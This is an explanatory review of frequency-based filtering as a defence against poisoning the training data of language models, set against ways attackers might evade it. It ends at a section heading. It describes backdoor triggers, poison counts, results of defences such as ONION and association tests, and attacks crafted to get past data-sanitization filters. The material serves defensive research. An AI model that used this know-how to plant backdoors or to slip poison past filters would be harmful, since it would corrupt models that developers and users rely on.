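# Frequency-based filtering as a defence against data poisoning

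## What data poisoning is and what a frequency filter counts

In data poisoning, an attacker puts harmful examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model later misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Frequency-based filtering is one proposed defence. Before training, the developer counts how often words, documents or sources occur in the data and removes those above or below a set limit, usually the rare ones. The method is easy to explain and takes little computation. However, it assumes that poisoned examples look unusual, which may limit how well it can protect language models and the chatbots that run on them.

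### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable next time. Training doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a false claim changes the parameters in the same way as a correct one.

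Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training, and it uses general text. The whole body of text is called the training corpus. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers get that much by scraping the public web and running the pages through a curation pipeline, a series of steps that sorts pages by language and discards junk and copies. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says the raw material includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish text that might end up in training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that a model learns frequent tokens early and rare ones substantially later. Because the model does still learn the rare ones, even uncommon text can have an effect.

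Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that follows pretraining and uses chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. A fine-tuning set may have thousands of examples, while a pretraining corpus has billions of documents, so it helps to distinguish the poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents, from the poison rate, which is their share of the corpus. Two hundred poisoned examples are a tenth of a 2,000-example fine-tuning set but a tiny fraction of the web. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the effects of even tiny poison rates can survive safety training and carry over into later updates.

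Chatbots give attackers another way to poison training data. What a user types normally affects only that conversation, not the model's parameters. But some providers save conversations or thumbs-up ratings and later train on them, so their users are writing training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users turned abusive within a day in 2016, is the usual warning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a 7-billion-parameter model using only prompts and ratings. However, their poison made up a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, a share that one user of a large service would struggle to reach.

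### What attackers want, control and know

NIST classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability attacks degrade a model's performance in general. In 2008, for example, an attack made spam filters flag so much legitimate mail that they stopped being useful. Developers usually notice the overall drop in accuracy. Targeted attacks change a model's output on a few chosen subjects, for instance by making it produce a false claim about one company or medicine, and ordinary tests are unlikely to cover those subjects.

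A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Early attacks on text models used meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*). Whole sentences and writing styles can also serve as triggers (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*). Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is how often the planted behaviour appears when the attacker wants it, and they also check that the model performs normally without the trigger. The planted behaviour can itself be general damage to the model's output. In Anthropic's experiments, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

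The field uses some terms inconsistently, and the ambiguity of "stealthy" matters for filtering. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers call an attack stealthy when its poison is hard to detect, and others when it needs only a small share of the data. An attack can have one property without the other; for example, a single page of random characters is a tiny share of a large corpus but is easy to spot.

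Attackers also differ in what they can reach:

- Someone who posts on the web controls the wording of a page but has no say over whether a developer collects it or what the pipeline does to it.
- A chatbot user controls prompts and ratings, while the model itself writes the replies.
- A data supplier can shape an entire dataset, including its labels, the correct answers attached to each example. (In a clean-label attack the labels are all correct, and the harm lies in the texts alone.)
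- An insider may be able to add documents after the filter has run, or change the filter.

A frequency filter offers some protection against poisoning by web posters, users and suppliers, but little against insiders. It offers no protection against what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that a poisoner needs to know only the corpus that the model might use, not the model's internals. For a frequency filter, it matters more whether the attacker knows that the filter exists, what it counts and where its limit lies. An attack designed around a known defence is called an adaptive attack. NIST wants defences tested against such attacks because, in the related field of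 doctored inputs to trained models, researchers have a history of publishing defences that held against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

### Why most words are rare

Languages use their words very unevenly. The regularity is known as Zipf's law, and Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf’s law revisited*, give it as a formula:

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{r^{\alpha}}$$

Here *r* is a word's rank from most to least frequent, *f* is how often the word occurs, *C* is a constant, and *α* is usually close to 1. If *α* is exactly 1, the tenth most frequent word occurs a tenth as often as the most frequent one.

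Word counts in the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, roughly follow this pattern. "The" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times; if frequency were strictly inversely proportional to rank, "of" would occur about 35,000 times and "and" about 23,300. About half of the corpus's 50,000 distinct words occur exactly once, so about one in every forty words of running text appears nowhere else in the corpus. A rule that deleted every document containing such a word would therefore delete almost any document longer than a paragraph or two.

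A bigger corpus does not make the problem go away. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, counted just over a trillion words of web text at Google, threw out every word that occurred fewer than 200 times, and still had 13.6 million distinct words. They were compiling statistics for uses such as translation and speech recognition and had no interest in poison, but their cut-off is a rarity filter in its simplest form. (They dropped entries from a table. A filter for training data has to decide whether to drop the word or the whole document around it, and the second choice costs far more text.)

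In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) ranked the tokens of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, by frequency. Grammatical words like "the" and "is" filled the top of the ranking and content words a wide middle. The bottom was mainly accidental noise, such as broken characters, stray symbols and scraps of other writing systems. Removing this noise is much of the appeal of filtering out rare tokens, but the tail of the ranking also contains unusual surnames and technical terms.

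### Three things to count

A rarity filter removes words or documents because they, or things like them, are rare. The developer chooses what to count. They can count words or short phrases, or they can count documents that resemble one another, so that a page with 500 near-copies scores 500. They can also ignore the text and count contributors (accounts, websites or data suppliers) and how much each has put in.

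A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of what to count matters. Someone makes up a herb called quillamint, writes a short article saying it cures migraine, and uses one account to paste the article onto 300 pages of a forum. The word "quillamint" appears once in each copy. A developer then collects all 300 copies in a corpus of a billion documents and a trillion words.

| What the developer counts | Count for the poison | Against the rest of the corpus |
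|---|---|---|
| The word "quillamint" | 300 in a trillion words | Very rare |
| Near-identical documents | A group of 300 | Very common, if most pages have few copies |
| Documents per contributor | 300 from one account | Very common, if most accounts supply a handful |

The poison is the same in every row. A contributor limit, which caps how much any one account, site or source can influence training, would catch this attacker. A word filter might not. For example, one with Franz and Brants' cut-off of 200 would leave quillamint in.

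A filter can also count how often a word appears alongside something else. An association test looks for words tied too closely to one label or outcome. For example, every document that mentions quillamint also mentions migraine, and few real herbs appear in such a narrow context. The test's weakness is that many legitimate words also appear only in narrow contexts.

### Removing the common and removing the rare

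Most curation pipelines already count documents for deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated documents. This saves computation and tends to improve the model. A rarity filter removes rare text, which is nearly the opposite of what deduplication removes.

The usual method goes roughly as *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes it. The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five characters. The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together (the Jaccard similarity). Comparing every pair in a corpus of billions would take far too long, so the program condenses each document into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 bands of 8, and compares only documents that agree on an entire band. For two documents of similarity *s*, the chance of that is about

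$$1 - (1 - s^{8})^{14}$$

which comes to 92% at a similarity of 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. Pairs that pass the check at 0.8 join a cluster, and one document from each cluster survives.

Even this well-established procedure misses some near-copies, as the formula implies, and treats some distinct documents as copies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline built for speed and for catching as many copies as possible. Its developers "accept some false positives at scale", and in some highly repetitive clusters they removed documents without the full comparison. Other developers also look for repeated passages. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) first removes near-identical documents and then targets passages that recur in different ones.

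Deduplication would cut 300 copies of the quillamint article to one, which would still contain the claim. It also keeps any page that resembles no other page, whatever that page contains.

The order of counting and deduplication also matters. If the developer counts words before deduplication, quillamint scores 300 and passes a cut-off of 200, but if they count afterwards, it scores 1 and fails. Document counts are useful only before deduplication, because afterwards every remaining page looks unique and the evidence of mass posting is gone. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, deduplicates before it filters, but records how many documents each cluster of duplicates held. These cluster sizes are kept so that some documents can be repeated in training, but a developer could also use them to look for poison.

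### Thresholds and their errors

Every filter of this kind needs a threshold, the count below or above which it removes text. False acceptance is the share of the poison that the filter lets through, and false rejection is the share of the clean text that it removes. Moving the threshold normally reduces one and increases the other. In a large corpus, even a low false rejection can mean removing far more clean documents than poisoned ones. In the invented billion-document corpus, a filter with a false rejection of just 1% removes about ten million clean documents to catch at most 300 poisoned ones. That may be acceptable if the ten million were mostly junk.

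Many filters replace the raw count with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where the probability is the one the model gives to each token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes account of order, which word counts ignore. Shuffle the words of a sentence and the counts stay the same while the perplexity shoots up.

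Perplexity filtering is slow because a model has to process the whole corpus. Seo and colleagues built a substitute that uses only word frequencies. For each document, they compute the average and spread of the logarithms of its tokens' frequencies, then discard the documents farthest from the corpus median on either side. The filter therefore removes more than documents full of rare tokens. It also removes pages that are mostly blank space, which is one of the most common tokens. On a corpus of about 6 billion tokens, this took 15 minutes on ordinary processors, while perplexity filtering took 216 hours of GPU time. Models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on the half of the corpus that remained averaged 9.2 on a normalised score across 20 benchmarks, compared with 8.2 after perplexity filtering and 5.8 with neither filter. This is good evidence that counting token frequencies can clean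 a corpus with little compute, but it doesn't show whether the method works against attackers, because nobody had added poisoned documents to the corpus.

One of their side experiments is more relevant to defence. They mixed articles from Chinese Wikipedia into the English corpus and set the filter to flag the most extreme 10% of documents. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English, the filter flagged nearly all of it as noise. Above 20%, it flagged Chinese articles at about the same rate as random removal would. The quality of the articles had not changed. A frequency filter measures how common similar text is in the corpus, so it can't distinguish decent text that is rare there from rubbish.

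NIST is cautious about cleaning training data as a defence against poisoning. Cleaning methods assume that poisoned examples differ from normal ones, and against backdoor attacks they work better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data than when the attack is stealthy. NIST adds that finding the poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". Much of the research behind this judgement concerns images and small classifiers, so the judgement may not hold for language models.

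A separate line of work uses Fourier analysis to study a model's mapping from inputs to outputs in "frequency space", which is unrelated to how often words occur. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence based on this approach.

### Four views

Some argue that frequency filtering is worthwhile because much poisoned text is crude enough to stand out in word counts. Critics answer that an attacker who knows about the filter will write ordinary-looking text, so the filter will catch only careless attackers. Others object that rare text includes small languages and specialist knowledge, and that a model trained without it is worse. A fourth view is that developers should worry less about which words are rare and instead limit how much any one contributor can influence training, especially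 where a chatbot learns from its users.

Some of this disagreement is about values, namely how much lost text a given amount of safety is worth. More of it is about three questions of fact: whether a hidden trigger has to be rare, how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, and whether poison scattered across the web reaches the training corpus.

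## The case for filtering: crude poison can be found by counting

Supporters of frequency filtering argue that much known poison is crude, and that counting finds crude poison with little enough computation to use on a whole corpus. Their argument doesn't require filtering to stop every attacker. Early attacks on text models mostly added a nonsense word, or one fixed sentence, to otherwise normal text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) noted in *ONION* that almost all the attacks known at the time inserted text unrelated to its surroundings. Such insertions make a sentence read badly, and an attacker usually has to repeat them many times before a model learns them. A defender can measure both the bad fit and the repetition.

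Frequency filtering takes little compute. If the running time of Seo and colleagues' filter grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, filtering the 11 trillion tokens in NIST's estimate would take about 460 hours on the same processors, or roughly a day on twenty such machines. Perplexity filtering would take something like 400,000 GPU hours. A developer can therefore justify running a frequency filter even if it catches only careless attackers.

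Official guidance cautiously supports filtering. NIST warns that cleaning works better against backdoors when there is a lot of poisoned data, and several of the results below are consistent with this.

### Rare words that control the answer

Half the distinct words in a corpus may occur only once, so rarity alone doesn't make a word suspicious. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) combined rarity with a measure of how strongly the word affects the model's output.

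In Kurita and colleagues' experiments, the attacker publishes a pretrained model containing a backdoor, and the victim downloads it and fine-tunes it for a task such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A filter on training data can't stop this kind of attack, called model poisoning, but later filters for training data use the same detection idea. Kurita and colleagues assumed that the attacker would pick rare triggers, because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor by accident and expose it, and because fine-tuning on text full of that word would probably overwrite the planted behaviour.

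To find the triggers, they inserted each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and recorded how often the model switched to the attacker's preferred label, which they called the label flip rate. Then they plotted each word's flip rate against its frequency in a large collection of books. On film reviews and offensive tweets, the triggers formed a separate cluster, with far higher flip rates than other rare words. On spam email the triggers stood out less because the attack had worked less well. The best version that left the spam filter usable flipped only about 58% of spam messages. A weak backdoor is harder to see on the plot, but it does less damage.

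The method checks one word at a time, and Kurita and colleagues expected triggers made of several words to need a better method. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) suggests they were right. It tested a three-word trigger phrase on FLAN-T5, a small model trained to follow instructions. The whole phrase made the model label 99% of negative film reviews as positive, while a single word from it did so for 21%. On a model with no backdoor, the whole phrase had this effect on about 10% of reviews. A one-word flip test could therefore easily have missed the trigger.

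### Words that spoil a sentence

ONION, the method that Qi and colleagues proposed, looks for words that don't fit their sentence. For a sentence with perplexity $p_0$, it deletes each word in turn, recomputes the perplexity, and gives word *i* the suspicion score

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. If deleting a word makes the sentence much easier to predict, the score is high. ONION removes every word above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier. The language model that computes the perplexities is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

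Nonsense words often score very high. The trigger "tq" scored 211 in one film review, and "mn" scored 149 in another. But "mb" scored 86.88 in a third, slightly below the 86.90 that "soccer" scored in a clean review. Any threshold low enough to catch that "mb" would also delete "soccer".

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three datasets and two kinds of classifier, against five attacks. Attack success fell by 56 percentage points on average, and accuracy on clean text fell by about one point. In one case they examined more closely, the attacker used nonsense words as triggers against BERT, a widely used language model from Google, and ONION found 76% of them. The attack succeeded 18% of the time when ONION removed the trigger and every time when it didn't. About 44% of the words ONION deleted from poisoned sentences were harmless, and most of the harmless words it deleted were rare, so in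 practice a perplexity score partly measures rarity.

Later tests of *ONION* gave mixed results. *RAP* (2021), a paper on a rival defence, found that it did well against two rare-word attacks but poorly when the trigger was a natural sentence. Wang, Wang and colleagues retested it against a nonsense-word trigger in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2025). The attack still succeeded 29% of the time on film reviews, 46% on hate speech and 97% on news stories.

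ONION is also a poor fit for cleaning a corpus, because Qi and colleagues designed it to clean what users type into a finished model. If it misses a quarter of the triggers there, about a quarter of the attacks get through, but a quarter of the poison left in training data may be enough to plant the whole backdoor. That could explain a result in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), where cleaning the poisoned data with ONION left attack success at about 99%. The compute required is also a problem, since the language model has to run again for every word in the corpus.

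### Documents with the wrong mix of words

Seo and colleagues' filter judges whole documents by the average and spread of their token frequencies. If $p(x)$ is a token's share of all the tokens in the corpus, a document of *N* tokens gets two scores:

$$\mu_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i), \qquad \sigma_d = \operatorname{std}\big[p(x_1),\dots,p(x_N)\big]$$

The first score is the mean of the log frequencies, and the second is the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves. Both rely on an idea from linguistics that normal sentences mix grammatical words and content words in fairly steady proportions. A document far from the median on either score therefore probably isn't normal prose.

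The mean picks up blank pages and pages full of special characters, while the standard deviation picks up pages that string together ordinary nouns without grammar, such as keyword spam. Both scores also agree fairly well with perplexity. When Seo and colleagues flagged the most extreme 10% of documents by each measure, nearly half of those flagged by the mean were also flagged by perplexity.

Seo and colleagues wrote on a conference slide that their filter is "only good for filtering 'noisy' data", and that it misses text with a normal mix of words but nothing useful for the model to learn. But some poison is noisy, because it consists of garbled text that no person would write. A developer who already runs the filter to get a better model would remove some of that poison without extra work.

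### Counting words together with labels

The methods so far look for text that is odd in itself. He and colleagues started from what a trigger has to do. A backdoor forms when the model learns that the trigger predicts the attacker's chosen answer, so the trigger and that answer have to keep turning up together in the training data. Their association test measures how strongly a word *a* goes with a label *y*:

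$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1-p(y))/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples that contain the word, $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of those examples with the label, and $p(y)$ is the label's share of the whole dataset. The numerator is the difference between the label's share among examples containing the word and the share expected if the word had nothing to do with the label. The denominator is the difference that chance would typically produce in *n* examples.

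Suppose that half the film reviews in a dataset are positive, and that a trigger appears only in reviews labelled positive. Then

$$z = \frac{1 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

A trigger with 9 uses scores 3, and one with 400 uses scores 20. A score of 3 doesn't stand out, because about 20 words in a vocabulary of 15,000 would exceed it by chance, but a score of 20 is very unlikely to occur by chance. Words don't score high just for being common. For example, a word that appears in 400 reviews, 60% of them positive, scores 4.

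The association test therefore catches only frequent triggers, whereas a rarity filter catches only rare ones. He and colleagues treated a word as suspicious if its score was about 18 standard deviations or more from the average. If the scores of ordinary words varied only by chance, a perfect trigger would have to appear at least 324 times to reach that threshold.

He and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with between about 12,000 and 108,000 training examples, and poisoned 20% of each. One attack inserted rare nonsense words, another inserted a fixed sentence, and a third reworded the text into an unusual sentence structure. The filter deleted the examples that contained suspicious words, and they then fine-tuned BERT on the rest. The table gives false acceptance (poison missed) followed by false rejection (clean text removed), in percent.

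| Training data | Nonsense words | Fixed sentence | Unusual structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 24.6 | 1.2 / 26.5 |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.9 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.0 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 12.1 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 2.9 |

The filter found all the poison from both insertion attacks on every dataset. It also threw away 24.6% of the clean film reviews, probably because the fixed sentence in that experiment, "I watched this movie", uses words that are common in clean reviews.

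He and colleagues also scored grammatical structures in the same way, and ran that filter before the word filter. Against the insertion attacks, the two filters together cut the attack success rate to almost exactly that of a model trained without poison. That rate isn't zero, because a clean model makes mistakes too. For the nonsense words on film reviews, it was 9%, the same as after filtering. The combined filter was wasteful, keeping between 56% and 81% of each dataset when a perfect filter would have kept 80%. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed, but these are narrow tasks with plenty of similar examples, and losing that text might harm a general chatbot more.

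The unusual sentence structure was harder to defend against. On news topics, the combined filter removed 93% of the poison, but the remaining 7%, about 2% of the filtered training set, was enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time. Results also depended on the model. On the question data, the same filter left attack success at 19% for BERT but at 60% for RoBERTa, a more accurate model of similar design.

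In an appendix, He et al. repeated the inserted-word attack with words of low, medium and high frequency, on film reviews and on questions. Without a defence, every version succeeded at least 99% of the time. With the association test, success fell to between 5% and 9%, and common triggers, which a plain rarity filter would have let through, did no better than rare ones. This is the best evidence that counting works even when the attacker chooses common words.

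The filter still has to count a feature that suits the attack. When He and colleagues scored pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the nonsense-word attack again succeeded 100% of the time, presumably because a word inserted at random has different neighbours each time.

### Repetition is what the model learns from

Wang and colleagues' 2025 study helps to explain why the association test works. They treat a backdoor as a kind of memorisation. The model doesn't memorise a whole document. It memorises one element (a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style) that many poisoned examples share. For a simplified case with two labels, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

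$$R < \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log d + \log(1/\delta)}{2N_e}}$$

*R* is the backdoor's error rate on new text containing the trigger, and $\hat{R}$ is its error rate on the poisoned training examples. *d* is the number of different models that training could produce, and $N_e$ is the number of poisoned examples. If the attacker plants four times as many examples, the second term halves, so the backdoor carries over more reliably to new text.

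Wang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor needs repeated elements to succeed. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it only gives an upper bound on the error, and the actual error could be far lower even with few examples. Their experiment is better support. They fine-tuned BERT on 6,920 film reviews with different amounts of poison. With 25 or fewer poisoned reviews, the attack worked less than half the time. With about 59 (0.85%), it worked 89% of the time.

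Their defence counts how many examples contain each element and keeps those found in more than 0.5% of examples as candidate triggers. On film reviews this cut 15,104 words to 368 candidates. Most are ordinary words like "is", so a second step separates them from triggers. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, inserts each candidate into texts that lack it, and checks whether the model switches to a single label at least 85% of the time. This is close to Kurita and colleagues' flip test, except that the defender chooses candidates because they are common. The defender then deletes every example containing a confirmed trigger and trains again.

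Across three datasets and four attacks, average attack success fell from 93% to 11%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. At the 0.85% poison rate, success fell from 89% to 11%. If the labels were balanced, a trigger in 59 examples would score less than 8 on He and colleagues' test, well short of their cut-off. The second step therefore catches poison that the association score alone could miss. It has some false alarms, such as on a hate-speech dataset, where it flagged three common slurs along with the planted trigger because those words do predict the label "offensive".

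These results mean an attacker must plant enough copies of the trigger for the model to learn it, but few enough that it doesn't stand out in the counts. Whether such a range exists depends on the size of the corpus, because the theorem uses the number of poisoned examples, while the 0.5% cut-off is a share of the corpus. That cut-off is 35 examples in a corpus of 6,920 reviews and five million in one of a billion documents.

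### Pretraining text has no labels

A fair objection is that the association test can't be run until someone specifies which outcome to count. The labels on film reviews supply that outcome, but web pages have no such labels.

This matters less for fine-tuning, where each example pairs an input with an answer. Raghuram and colleagues report that a defence based on word counts detected poisoned instruction data and identified the trigger words. Wang and colleagues tested their method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions in free text. The attacker had poisoned 1% of the instruction data so that the model wrote negative answers about one politician. The defence cut attack success from 44.5% to zero, while answer quality fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. It worked even though the trigger, the politician's name, was not a rare word. But this was a single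 attack, and a defender who thinks to check for negative tone can easily use it as a label.

Machine translation is further from classification, because every sentence has a different correct answer. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) used the translation as the outcome. The program matches phrases in the original with phrases in the translation and keeps the pairs that recur. It then samples sentences containing each pair and checks whether deleting or replacing the translated phrase makes them more fluent. If it usually does, the program discards every sentence with that pair.

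The results depended heavily on the attack. In one German-to-English attack, a nonsense word in the German text made the system insert a long malicious phrase. The filter found 99.7% of that poison, and attack success fell from 89% to zero. When the attacker swapped one plausible word for another, the filter found only 11.5% of the poison, and attack success fell from 58% to 41%. Translation quality was about the same with and without the filter.

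Pretraining text has no such pairs. A developer could instead count how often each token follows another, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible pairs, and many harmless pairs are also strongly associated, as "Francisco" usually follows "San". For a general corpus, the association test is practical only if the developer can guess what harm the attacker wants and count instances of it.

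### Small poison rates

The other obvious objection is that 20% is an unrealistic amount of poison, because an attacker who posts on the web can't write a fifth of the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, a share 200 times smaller, and concludes that filters would need to find nearly all the poison. He and colleagues' result on news topics, where removing 93% of the poison achieved nothing, also suggests this.

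They did try lower rates, with the unusual sentence structure and the single-word test. At 1% poison on the question data, the test missed only 0.4% of the poison, and attack success fell from 87% to 4%. Two rival methods, which search a trained model's internal representations, missed 99% and 72%. The test did worse on film reviews, where it missed 17% of the poison and attack success fell only from 76% to 38%. In both cases it also removed about a fifth of the clean examples, which is a lot to lose when only 1% of the data is poisoned.

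A low rate isn't fatal to the association test, though, because the score depends on the number of uses and not on their share of the corpus. For a trigger that always comes with the attacker's outcome, the formula simplifies to

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(1-p)}{p}}$$

where *p* is how common the outcome is in general. If 0.1% of a billion documents contained the trigger, *n* would be a million, and the score would be 1,000 even for an outcome as common as a coin landing heads. Small counts are the real difficulty. The 250 documents in Anthropic's experiments would score about 16 for an outcome with a probability of one half, just under He and colleagues' cut-off.

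A rarer outcome raises the score. If 1% of documents contained gibberish, a trigger in 250 documents that all turned into gibberish would score 157. A harmless word, such as the name of a village football club, would also score 157 if it appeared in 250 documents, all of them match reports, and match reports made up 1% of the corpus. Counting doesn't distinguish the two, so someone has to look at the outcome and judge whether it is harmful.

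Wang and colleagues' second step, testing candidates on a trained model, could settle such cases, but for a chatbot it would mean pretraining a model on the suspect corpus just to find out what to delete. A small trial model would take less compute but might miss the backdoor, because in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* the same share of poison worked better on larger models.

One experiment avoids both objections, because it used unlabelled pretraining text and very little poison. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, wanted to help the owners of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. They added computer-generated passages that taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, this worked when the passages made up less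 than 0.005% of the training tokens. The passages were ungrammatical strings of broken words and stray names. When the researchers ran an NVIDIA quality classifier on them, it marked every one as low quality. A developer who routinely discards low-quality pages would have removed all the poison without suspecting an attack.

This is more encouraging for filtering in general than for counting, because the classifier is a trained model and Bouaziz and colleagues didn't try a frequency filter. A frequency filter might well have caught the passages, since they resemble the ungrammatical word lists that Seo and colleagues' filter removes. Bouaziz and colleagues also don't report how much clean text the classifier would reject. They say that a perplexity filter would work too, and report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison. That figure is hard to interpret, because ordinary prose can score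 about the same and they give no figure for clean text. (The number would make more sense as the logarithm of the perplexity.) They didn't try to disguise the passages, and they expect that further work could make them harder to spot.

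## The case against: an attacker who knows the filter can write ordinary text

Bouaziz and colleagues didn't disguise their poison, but critics of frequency filtering expect a serious attacker to do so. A filter removes text that differs from clean text in some measurable way, so an attacker who can guess what it measures can keep the poison within the range of clean text.

The argument also works only if text within normal limits can do harm, which isn't obvious. Many defenders have assumed that training on poison that closely resembles clean data shouldn't change the model much. Researchers have tested this assumption since 2017, first on small classifiers and later on language models.

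### Calculating the worst case

Testing a filter against known attacks says little about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead estimated the most damage that any attack could do. They studied simple classifiers that sort examples into two classes, and they represented each example as a list of numbers *x*. For text, the list has one number per word in the vocabulary, so the filter works on word counts. It keeps an example with label *y* only if

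$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2 \le r_y$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average of all examples with that label and $r_y$ is the threshold. A second rule limits the distance along the line between the two averages. If *F* is the set of examples that pass both rules, the worst case is roughly

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of *n* clean examples, $D_p$ is the poison, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and *L* is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. The defender chooses the best-fitting model, and the attacker chooses the poison that makes the best fit as bad as possible. If *M* is small, nothing that passes the filter can do much harm. The estimate assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter removes little of value from the clean data.

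On two sets of images, none of the attacks Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error rate above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The calculated limits on the error rate were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and the researchers think this gives an attacker more ways to get past the filter.

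Their filter also had the unrealistic advantage of being given the true averages of the clean data. A real developer has to compute the averages from data that may already contain poison. With 5% poison or less, the image sets were still safe. With 30%, the attacker could shift the averages, and the error rate on one image set rose to 40%. A frequency filter has the same weakness if it takes its frequencies from the corpus it is cleaning. Seo and colleagues' filter, for example, stopped singling out Chinese articles once the corpus contained enough of them. But someone posting on the web would struggle to supply close to 30% of a pretraining corpus.

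### One attack against five filters

The same three researchers then designed attacks to get past filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five ways of finding outliers, including distance from the class average, distance from the nearest neighbours and poor fit to a trained model. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. Adding 3% poison, or about 124 emails to a set of 4,137, raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. The same percentage of poison raised a film-review classifier's error rate from 12% to 29%.

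Koh and colleagues required an attack to work against all five filters, so the attacker didn't need to know which one the defender used. They explain that outlier detectors are good at finding errors that arise independently. But an attacker chooses all the poison together and can make each example look normal among the others.

Their attacker otherwise knew a great deal, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this kind of assumption by arguing that relying on secrecy is bad security practice and that a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. The assumption is reasonable for a developer who publishes both the corpus and the filter, but less so for an unpublished pipeline, because someone posting on the web can only guess at the rest of the corpus.

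A bigger gap between this result and the critics' claim is that the poison in these experiments was lists of word counts, and Koh and colleagues accept that there might be no grammatical sentence to match them. They showed that an attacker can beat a filter based on word counts, but not that the attacker can do so with text that reads normally. A developer would also probably notice if a spam classifier suddenly got a quarter of its answers wrong.

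Experiments on images suggest that more complex models don't solve the problem. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), the attacker made small changes to images used to train a neural network. An outlier filter removed 500 images, 248 of them poisoned. Removing 500 at random would have caught about 200 poisoned ones.

### Poison that never mentions its trigger

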